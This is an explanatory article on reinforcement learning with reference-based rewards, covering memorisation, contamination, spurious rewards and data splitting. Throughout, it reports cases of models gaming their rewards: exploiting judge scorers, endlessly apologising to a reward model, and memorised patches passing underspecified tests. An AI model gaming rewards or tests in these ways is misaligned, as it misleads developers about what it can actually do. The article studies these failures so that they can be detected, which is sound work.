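# Training on rewards computed from one source's reference data: memorisation, reward hacking and contrastive negatives

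## What a reference-based reward is and how it can be gamed

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. In mathematics, a program can compute the score by comparing the model's final answer with an answer key. For summaries, essays or conversation, developers often score the output by its resemblance to a text that a person wrote. Both scores are reference-based rewards. They take little compute and give training a fixed target, but a model can sometimes score well without acquiring the ability that the score is meant to measure.

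In an invented example, developers want a language model to reply as one forum user would. They collect several hundred threads in which the user took part. Each prompt is a thread up to the user's first reply, and that reply is the reference. The user is the source of the references. The model being trained is the policy, which assigns each prompt a probability distribution over possible replies. Each reply sampled from the policy during training is a rollout, and its reward is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely it matches the reference.

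In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model in nearly this way as a baseline for their own method, using data from 1,282 Reddit users instead of one. A second language model, the judge, read the user's history, the thread and both replies, then scored how much of the real reply's content the rollout had captured.

### The set-up

There are N prompts x, each with a reference y*. A similarity score s compares two texts and reaches its maximum of 1 when they are identical. The reward for output y on prompt x is

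r(x, y) = s(y, y*)

and training tries to raise the average of r over the N prompts and over the rollouts that the policy π produces for them. Call that average J(π).

J has no term for forum users or how they think. A lookup table that stores the N pairs and prints y* for the matching x scores J = 1, the maximum for any policy. For a thread that is not in the table, it must print a default, which will match the user's reply only by luck.

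On the training set, a policy that has learned to imitate the user scores lower than the table, because the reward is highest for recalling the recorded reply. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated users, points out that an exact copy of the real reply is optimal under its own objective, but that users would not reproduce their own replies if asked twice. Someone who disagrees may write "bad idea" one day and "not a good start" the next. So a policy that drew its replies from the same distribution as the user would still score below 1 on most threads.

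### From rewards to updates

Most of the recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of rollouts, scores them all, and computes each one's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends only on how a rollout compares with the others for the same prompt.

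If every rollout in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) reports this problem with groups of four and an exact-match reward, and recommends graded rewards when larger groups would take too much compute. Graded rewards can be gamed, however, because they give credit for any partial resemblance, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If four rollouts earned 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.45, and the last scored higher only because it ended with the user's favourite emoji, its advantage would be about 1.73, the same as if it had led by 0.5 instead of 0.05.

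Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the training objective as the policy moves away from a fixed earlier model π₀, usually the one from which training began. Training then maximises J(π) − β·KL(π‖π₀). The KL term is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to outputs that were unlikely under π₀. (The literature calls π₀ the "reference model", which has nothing to do with reference texts.) The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, while *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) used 0.001. According to Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the textbook just mentioned, a higher penalty reduces the damage from optimising a reward too far but can slow training. Lambert also notes in his lectures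 that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so a memorised reply and a real improvement are penalised equally if they shift the probabilities by the same amount.

### Four ways to gain reward without the skill

The most direct way to game the reward is to recall the item's reference. On a thread it has seen many times in training, the policy repeats the user's joke. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) shows the effect on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, by comparing two models. One was trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means reproducing each reference token by token. It had the higher BLEU on 1,000 training prompts, but on 1,000 development prompts its lead vanished and then reversed. The other was rewarded for the reference's key words and phrases, and it scored about equally well on both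 sets. The gap between training and development scores therefore depends on what the model is trained to match, and using references does not always produce it.

A policy can also copy source artefacts, which are features that recur in a source's references but are not part of the skill. Wu and colleagues describe a model that, in supervised training, picked up a user's heavy use of emojis but missed the points the user made. *MIMESIS* (2026), which presents a more recent user simulator, notes more generally that matching a user's wording does not necessarily capture the motive behind the reply.

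Generic text can score well without any knowledge of the item and with little knowledge of the source. Suppose "Sorry, that sounds rough, hope it works out" scores 0.35 against nearly every reply our forum user has posted. A specific guess at the user's opinion scores 0.60 when it is right and 0.10 when it is wrong, and the policy guesses right four times in ten. The specific guess then averages 0.30, less than the platitude. These numbers are made up, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe generic, plausible replies as a common failure of conversational models, and they scored specificity separately for that reason. Contrastive negatives, which are texts the output should not match, address the same weakness by changing the reward.

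The remaining way to game the reward is to find outputs that the scorer overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a scoring model that had come to give high marks to any response containing an apology; the policy kept apologising until training collapsed. That scorer judged outputs by learned preference, and comparison with a reference seems to make such exploits harder to reach. In *Echo-N1* (2025), which concerns emotionally supportive dialogue, reward hacking began after about 3,000 training samples when the scorer judged the policy's response alone, and after about 4,000 when it compared the response with a stored good answer. This is one comparison with one scorer, and the stored answer only delayed the hacking. In the main method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a judge rates on a scale from 1 to 7 which of two replies the real user wrote. After the policy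 exploited the judge in preliminary runs, they stopped rewarding any score above 5. A policy whose reply is rated much more human than the real user's may be exploiting the judge.

The four ways overlap in practice. A policy that writes long replies because the source does, and also gains reward because the judge scores longer replies higher anyway, is doing two of them at once. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader classification that includes tampering with the tests or tools used for scoring, which a policy that only writes text cannot do.

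### Overfitting and over-optimisation

In *Lecture 9*, Lambert distinguishes two failures that can occur while the reward rises. Overfitting is a generalisation problem, in which the score improves on the training examples but worsens on held-out ones, even though both are measured the same way. In over-optimisation, the score improves on held-out examples too but no longer reflects what the developers wanted. The fault is in the measure itself, so testing on more held-out prompts will not reveal it.

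A model can overfit without its held-out reward falling. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the MATH problem set for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Success on training and validation problems rose together for five epochs. After that, training success rose from 68.69% to 77.06% while validation success stayed near 72%. Chen and colleagues think the later epochs made the model more reliable on the same training problems, which is a milder form of overfitting than reciting answers.

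An early example of over-optimisation comes from summarisation. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) trained a model on news articles with a reward based on ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a summary and its reference. On test articles, the model scored 41.16 on ROUGE-1, against 38.30 for the same architecture without reinforcement learning. Human raters judged summaries of 100 of those articles and put readability at 4.18 out of 10, down from 6.76. One of the reinforced summaries trails off into "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and still has a higher ROUGE score than the readable version of the same story. Memorisation can't explain this, because the model had never seen the test articles. Combining the ROUGE reward with ordinary likelihood training avoided the collapse, raising readability to 7.04 while keeping part of the ROUGE gain.

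Gandhi and colleagues found something similar in everyday dialogue. Their judge rewarded replies for resembling the real next utterance and covering its content. The reward rose steadily, but the average log-probability that the model assigned to real human replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 when the model reasoned before answering. The judge-trained models won no blind comparisons with the real reply, whereas the untrained model had won 36.5%. Because the reward was measured during training, the case for over-optimisation depends partly on the outputs, which were wordy and over-accommodating rather than recited.

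Wang, Zhang and colleagues got better results with a similarity reward. Human judges preferred the trained model's Reddit replies to the real ones 52% of the time, compared with 41% for the supervised model they started from. The judge used for the reward also penalised content the real reply didn't support, and they separately penalised replies of the wrong length. These penalties may partly explain the better results.

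In its pure form, each way of gaming leaves its own trace in the rewards:

| Way of gaining reward | Gain on unseen prompts, same source | Gain on prompts from other sources | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the item's reference | Disappears | Disappears | Overfitting |
| Copying source artefacts | Persists | Shrinks or disappears | Over-optimisation within the source, overfitting across sources |
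| Writing generic text | Persists | Persists where the references are of a similar kind | Over-optimisation |
| Exploiting the scorer | Persists | Persists | Over-optimisation |

Held-out data can fail to reveal that a policy has learned source artefacts. If the held-out threads come from the same forum user, the emoji habit raises the reward there too, so the policy appears to generalise. Testing on threads from other users exposes the habit.

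### The item gap and the source gap

These traces can be measured with two differences, both calculated from gains. A gain is the reward after training minus the reward before it, and it is used because one set of prompts may be easier than another.

- Item gap = gain on training prompts − gain on unseen prompts from the same source.
- Source gap = gain on unseen prompts from the training source − gain on prompts from other sources.

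Suppose, again with invented figures, that our forum policy's score rises from 0.30 to 0.70 on its training threads, from 0.30 to 0.45 on new threads by the same user, and from 0.28 to 0.33 on threads by other users, scored against those users' own replies. The gains are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, so the item gap is 0.25 and the source gap is 0.10. Only 0.05 of the 0.40 gain on the training threads carries over to other users. For Chen and colleagues' model, the item gap is roughly 8 percentage points, counting from the fifth epoch.

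The item gap can be large even when the test score is respectable. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found that training reward under GRPO was well above what test performance reflected, and concludes that a model can overfit to the training data and still get satisfactory test results. Both gaps can also be close to zero when the policy is useless, because an exploit that works on every prompt raises all three gains together. Detecting such an exploit requires a measure of quality independent of s, such as the human readability ratings for the summaries.

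Some gains do transfer to other datasets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues took simulators trained on open-ended chat and tested them on task-oriented dialogues from a different dataset. The simulator trained with the similarity reward scored 0.313 for similarity to the real replies, compared with 0.179 for the supervised model it started from.

Whether a source gap is a fault depends on what the training is for. If the aim is a general skill, such as solving mathematics problems or summarising news, a gain that appears only against one source's references is a fault. If the aim is to imitate that source, the gain is intended, because a simulator of one forum user should match that user better than it matches anyone else, including in the use of emojis. An item gap is a fault even when the aim is imitation, because a simulator that can only repeat old posts is useless on a new thread.

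## How reinforcement learning comes to memorise references

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the reference itself, so every update raises the probability of the reference's next token. With a right-or-wrong reward, only the scoring program reads the answer key. The policy writes a solution, the program returns 1 or 0, and GRPO raises or lowers the probability of that solution. Each reward carries at most one bit of information, and much less when nearly every rollout is wrong. Identifying a three-digit answer takes about ten bits.

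The answer therefore has to come from the policy's own samples. The policy may hit on it by chance, after which training reinforces the hit. Or the model may have stored the answer during pretraining, its initial training on a very large body of text, so that reinforcement learning only has to bring it out. (Rewards computed from the probability that the policy gives to the reference's tokens are an exception, because they act on those tokens directly.)

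### Chance hits

Take an invented case. A policy cannot solve a certain mathematics problem, but 1% of its attempts happen to end in the right answer, 204. Training samples 8 rollouts each time it passes through the data. The probability of at least one hit in a single pass is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077, or 7.7%.

Fifty passes give 400 rollouts. If the guess rate stayed at 1% throughout, the probability of at least one hit would be

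1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

The guess rate is unlikely to stay at 1%, because training strongly reinforces each hit. With one correct rollout in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, giving the hit an advantage of about 2.65. With four correct rollouts, each of them would have an advantage of only 1. When all eight rollouts are wrong, as happens in 92% of passes at first, the advantages are all zero and don't move the policy away from 204. If one hit raised the guess rate to 3%, the chance of another in the next pass would be 22%. At a guess rate of 10%, it would be 57%.

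Reinforcement learning also needs rare successes to learn from hard problems. But a rollout that reaches the reference answer, 204, earns a reward of 1 whether or not its method was valid. Reinforcing a whole rollout that used a valid method should help with other problems. If the rollout made a mistake and still reached 204, training reinforces the mistake along with the number. Only the number is useful, and only on that problem.

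Short answers are the most exposed to memorisation because the policy can find them by chance. On a four-option multiple-choice question, blind guessing produces at least one correct answer in 90% of passes. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of writing our forum user's exact reply would have a 0.04% chance of doing so in 400 rollouts. A graded similarity score makes long replies easier to memorise, since the policy can earn credit for one matching phrase, keep it, and then find the next.

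Chen and colleagues observed a widening gap between training and validation success, which they attribute to greater reliability on familiar problems. Repeated chance hits could also produce this gap.

### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

If the model already holds the answer, the reward may not need to carry information about it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five rewards, then tested it on MATH-500, which consists of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The training problems came from a separate collection. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the test problems.

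| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Some of these results have ordinary explanations. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them still favoured mostly sound reasoning. To match any label, the model also had to finish its solution and give a readable answer. Neither explanation covers the coin-flip rewards. Under GRPO, random rewards give every rollout an expected advantage of zero, so the updates that raise and lower its probability should cancel out.

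The pushes from random rewards fail to cancel because of clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled the rollout. GRPO sets a band for ρ from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Once ρ is outside the band, a push further out has no effect, but a push back still does. Random rewards therefore produce pushes that cancel on average inside the band but only move ρ back towards it from outside.

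Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, work through the consequence with ε = 0.2. A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never leads to a downward push on that token. It does lead to an upward push if the token's probability falls below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either. Random rewards thus tend to strengthen whatever the model was already confident about.

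Shao and colleagues tested this account by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. None of those runs reproduced the steady improvement over 650 training steps, and performance rose or fell by chance when they repeated the runs with different random seeds.

Shao and colleagues think the random rewards strengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for solutions without code. Random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to more than 90%. Prompting the model to use code could also raise accuracy without training. It solved 64.4% of the problems when made to begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python". When only solutions without Python could earn a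 reward, the box-only reward no longer raised accuracy, but rewarding wrong answers still raised it on MATH-500.

Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse when trained on these uninformative or misleading rewards, known as spurious rewards. Spurious rewards also did little for Qwen on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems appeared after the model's training data ended. Rewards other than the correct answer changed its accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, whereas random rewards had added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. Memorised answers would help only with the 2024 problems, while a habit of writing code should help about equally in both years.

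### Testing for stored problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues looked for such a store directly. They gave the model the first part of each test problem and checked whether it could supply the rest word for word. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which concerns powers of 2, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B invented a different question. The table shows how often two models reproduced the last 40% of a problem exactly.

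| Test set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also produced the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench, Qwen's rate was 2.0%. Reasoning ability seems unlikely to explain correct answers to questions whose last 40% is missing, so the evidence for contamination of MATH-500 is strong.

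To test whether contamination caused the gains from spurious rewards, Wu, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called RandomCalculation. Their program randomly generates arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, so no model could have seen the problems before. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each for validation.

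The answers often run to many decimal places, and the model almost never got one exactly right. A right-or-wrong reward would have been zero nearly all the time, so they used a graded one. For an output a and a reference b,

reward = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b|/|b|, 1),

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the reference is 100 and the model gives 100.5, the absolute error costs 0.25 and the relative error 0.0025, for a reward of about 0.75.

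With this reward, the model improved steadily and passed the best score the untrained model had reached in 16 attempts per problem. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Inverting the reward, so that worse answers scored higher, quickly destroyed performance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards help only by leading the model to retrieve memorised answers.

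The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because RandomCalculation is not only newer than MATH-500 but also consists entirely of long arithmetic, where choosing a better way to set out a problem helps less. Their explanation through clipping doesn't distinguish memorised answers from existing habits either, because clipping would favour a habit the model is confident in just as it would an answer. They also report that the model's MATH-500 solutions changed less under random rewards than under correct ones. One would expect this whether training brought out memorised text or existing habits, since both would leave much of the text unchanged.

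Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed formatting placed around each prompt, considerably lowered the untrained model's accuracy on MATH-500. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model back to the level it reached without the template, so some of the gain may reflect neither recall nor better reasoning.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a different account of random rewards, in which clipped updates mainly change the entropy of the policy, meaning how widely it spreads its probability over possible outputs. The paper argues that its training problems were probably uncontaminated, because none of the datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That check does not cover the test problems, which are the subject of the partial-prompt results.

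### Tracing recall inside the model

If training does bring out stored answers, the change should be visible in the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, measured this with perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token | everything before it)).

Perplexity is 1 when a model is certain of every token and rises as the text becomes less expected. Yan and colleagues tracked it in Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 150 steps of training on incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the answers fell, while that of the full text, including the problem, rose. Both measures rose in the Llama and OLMo models used as controls. Qwen's perplexity stayed high on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues treated as free of contamination.

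To find where the change took place, they copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, a layer at a time, and checked whether this reproduced the trained model's accuracy. It did for layers up to 20, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no such pattern. In other measurements, the processing of supposedly memorised problems diverged most from that of other problems at layers 18 to 20.

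Yan and colleagues then restored the original weights in the feed-forward blocks of those three layers, which process each token's representation separately. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 problems they had classed as leaked and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath, but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench. This is evidence that the layers help produce the gains on particular datasets, but not that they hold the answers. The untrained model already scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 problems, and keeping the trained weights only in layers 18 to 20 did not recover the trained model's performance on MinervaMath.

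Yan and colleagues counted a problem from a contaminated set as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This criterion is weak because better formatting or more use of code could also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In a later test, they took 128 problems from MATH-500 that met this criterion and damped selected neurons in layer 19 whenever a detector flagged the prompt as a case of recall. The detector flagged 79 problems, and the model still solved 60 of them. Either the damping was too weak to prevent recall, or many of those answers did not depend on recall.

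There is similar doubt about MinervaMath. Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated because accuracy on it changed so much under spurious rewards, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of the benchmark's problems in the partial-prompt test. The model may have memorised the answers without the exact wording of the questions, or the gains may have another cause.

Accuracy on LiveMathBench rose slightly too. Yan and colleagues do not attribute this to memorisation, because the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards, and the model showed no sign of having memorised them. They suggest that training taught the model to set out solutions in a standard form and drew out abilities it already had. Shao and colleagues explain the larger gains on MATH-500 in a similar way, though memorisation could well have contributed there too. Recall looks like a substantial part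 of the gain on contaminated problems, but none of these experiments measures its exact share.

### Storing what the policy wrote

The spurious-reward experiments involve answers that were already in the model before reinforcement learning began. Chance hits can lead to memorisation only if training can also store something new that the policy happened to write. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) uses false statements to show that it can.

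Researchers trained six models from the Qwen and Olmo families on factual questions. Each rollout contained reasoning followed by an answer, and the reward depended only on the answer. A model's reasoning might place Mount Everest in Arizona while its answer correctly names Everest as the world's highest mountain. Because the answer is correct, GRPO reinforces the whole rollout, including the false location.

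For each training question with a correct rollout, Atmakuru and Goyal used another language model to pick out a false statement from the rollout's reasoning. They turned the statement into a multiple-choice question in which it counted as the answer. The memorisation score is the average rate at which later versions of the model chose that statement, minus the rate just before the update that rewarded it. For comparison, they did the same with false statements that the models produced on held-out questions.

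After one epoch of training, recall of the rewarded statements had risen by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for statements from the held-out questions. When training continued for a second epoch, the models generally kept the false statements they had picked up in the first. Correcting a statement later in the reasoning made almost no difference on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where corrected statements scored within 0.18 points of uncorrected ones.

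These results show that a model can store text from its own rewarded rollouts, but not that it stores references, since the false statements were not in the answer key. By analogy, if one rewarded rollout can leave a trace of an incidental false remark, it can presumably leave a trace of a correct guess, which is what earned the reward. The effect was strongest on questions with few correct rollouts. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this is because GRPO gives rare successes larger advantages, as in the example of the answer 204.

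The rise of 4.83 points needs careful interpretation because it is an average over many statements, most of which the model may not have learned at all, and because choosing a claim from four options is easier than producing it unprompted. In a separate check, the probability of generating the rewarded statements also jumped after the update, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the multiple-choice format.

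A KL penalty did little to stop the model from memorising references. On QuALITY, a set of questions about articles and short books, a penalty with β = 0.001 lowered the average score only from 5.66 to 5.14. Atmakuru and Goyal did not report the effect of stronger penalties. A fact takes up few tokens, so a model can probably learn one without diverging much from the initial model.

### Does reinforcement learning memorise less than fine-tuning?

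Several studies have found that reinforcement learning memorises less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or teaches something that memorisation cannot explain. In the best known, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model by each method on two tasks, then changed the tasks' rules.

In the first task, a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The second task was street navigation, with compass directions in training and instructions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. Each task had a text version and a version with images. The table shows the percentage of games solved or navigation steps taken correctly under the test rules.

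| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved performance every time and supervised fine-tuning reduced it, almost to zero in navigation. But reinforcement learning had little to memorise in the card game. The program that checked the equations accepted any that used all four cards and reached the target, so the reward did not depend on one stored answer. The game was also new, and changing its rules made recalled solutions unreliable. The fine-tuned models seem mainly to have learned the conventions of their training data, such as a king being worth 10, which is closer to copying a source artefact than to reciting individual answers.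 So Chu and colleagues measured something like a source gap.

Reinforcement learning also depended on supervised fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues used first to make the model's output format stable enough for the reward to work. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images, tries to narrow the gap between the two methods by filtering the fine-tuning data. If such filtering works, part of the difference comes from the training examples rather than the algorithm.

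Yiping Wang and colleagues introduced training on a single problem in 2025. Shao and colleagues report that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 26.0 points, nearly as much as training on thousands of correct answers. Storing one answer cannot help a model solve more than a hundred other problems, so the gain does not come from memorised training references. It could still come from recalling test answers seen in pretraining. When Shao and colleagues tried the method on other model families, it often produced no gain, the same pattern as with random rewards.

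*Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) compares direct fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on the same examples. It counts an example as memorised if the model, given the beginning of the example, produces a near-copy of the target and a control model that never trained on the example does not. A small Gemini model fine-tuned directly on the examples memorised 17.6% of them. In RLHF, the examples were used to train a reward model, which learns to score completions by how much people would prefer them. The policy trained against those scores memorised 0.9% of the examples.

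RLHF exposed the policy to the targets less directly than a reference-based reward would. The reward model had trained on the targets, but during reinforcement learning it scored each completion without comparing it with the stored target. The low figure therefore shows that the policy learns little of the target text through a learned reward, but it is weaker evidence about a reward that checks every rollout against the reference. In a separate test, Pappu and colleagues found that the policy had memorised fewer than 0.5% of its prompts after 70 epochs of reinforcement learning, but that reward also gave no credit for reproducing the stored text.

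Under a weak KL penalty, the policy in the code-completion study memorised almost none of the examples. It ended up answering every prompt with `#`, the symbol that opens a comment in Python, which many of the examples shared and which was easier to produce than a recalled example. Pappu and colleagues think this happened because comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines from which they had drawn the targets, all of which carried a positive label.

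A drawback of a strong KL penalty is that it helps to preserve whatever the starting model has memorised. Pappu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on a model that had memorised file paths resembling personal information and reproduced them in 54.8% of completions. That rate did not change under the strongest penalty but fell to 12.6% under the weakest.

In the contaminated experiments, unlike all of these, the model had already learned many of the test answers, and the test gave it credit for producing them. Chu and colleagues changed the rules so that old answers would fail, and Pappu and colleagues never rewarded the policy for matching a target. Neither study tested many passes over a fixed set of short answers, where chance matches are most likely to accumulate. The closest comparison using a reward based on references is the key-phrase experiment in *From Verifiable Dot to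 Reward Chain*, where only the supervised model did noticeably worse on new prompts. That result favours reinforcement learning, but the references were long texts, which a policy is very unlikely to reproduce by chance.

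## Preparing and splitting the reference data

Some precautions only work before training. Once a policy has trained on a set of references, it is hard to tell which ones it had memorised beforehand, and a source that supplied training data can no longer be used as an unseen source.

### Check what the base model can already reproduce

The first step is to find out which references the base model has memorised, because rewards on their prompts may only bring out those answers. This can happen with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model edits the project's code, and a program runs tests that the model has not seen. The reference, called the gold patch, is the fix that the project's developers wrote.

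OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. It stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: contamination and faulty tests.

OpenAI tested for contamination by giving GPT-5 each problem's description, gold patch and tests, and allowing it 15 turns to elicit the same material from another model. The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. In the cases that looked worst, a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three targets reproduced gold patches or exact problem details for some tasks. Gemini produced details of one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples without an overall rate, so the results show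 that contamination exists but not how common it is.

At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description did not mention. OpenAI chose these problems because o3 kept failing them, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set of 500. If all the other problems are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are faulty.

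The two faults are worse together. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem. Used as a training reward, that test would give 0 to a model that writes a correct fix under another name and 1 to a model that has memorised the project's real fix. OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen the problems were more likely to pass such underspecified tests.

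Tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed fixes that the tests had accepted, and they would not have merged many of them. OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. For 9.4% of the 731 tasks, the reviewing engineers' most common complaint was that the tests could pass an incomplete fix.

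Before training, a developer should sample the base model on every training prompt, run the partial-prompt test from the previous section, and either remove prompts whose references the model reproduces or report gains on them separately. A match is weak evidence when the reference is easy to guess, so Pappu and colleagues excluded targets shorter than ten tokens and targets that closely resembled their prompts. The developer should also read a sample of outputs that look right but score 0, to find tests like the `get_annotation` one. This takes time, as OpenAI's audits needed several rounds of expert review, and the three reviews per problem in 2024 had missed a lot.

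### Split by item and by source

An item-level split holds out some prompts and their references to measure the item gap, but it doesn't work if the data contains duplicates. According to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), the DAPO set of mathematics problems has only 17,391 distinct prompts, each appearing 100 times. A random split of that file would leave copies of almost every test prompt in the training data.

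Duplicates also arise when developers combine datasets. In *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*, Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026) used four collections of formal mathematics, one of which had taken 15–20% of its content from two others. They removed duplicates with SHA-256, which turns each text into a short code. Changing one character changes the code, so the method catches exact copies but misses reworded problems. Related items, such as several prompts from one forum thread, should also stay on the same side of the split.

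Even a clean item-level split cannot reveal source artefacts, such as our forum user's emojis, because they appear in both the training and held-out data. A source-level split holds out whole sources. For example, Wang, Zhang and colleagues split their Reddit data by user.

An early warning came from supervised learning in medical imaging. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital, or both. They kept all of each patient's X-rays on the same side of the split and held out a third source, Indiana University's hospital network. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

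| Training source | New patients, same source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Most of the apparent benefit from pooling, which scored 0.931, came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from each, partly from metal tokens that technicians put in the corner of the picture. The pooled classifier scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, about the same as the classifiers trained on one hospital.

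Zech and colleagues then built training sets of equal size that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at each hospital, the classifier scored 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 at the same hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The rise at the same hospitals is well established, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because that test set had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

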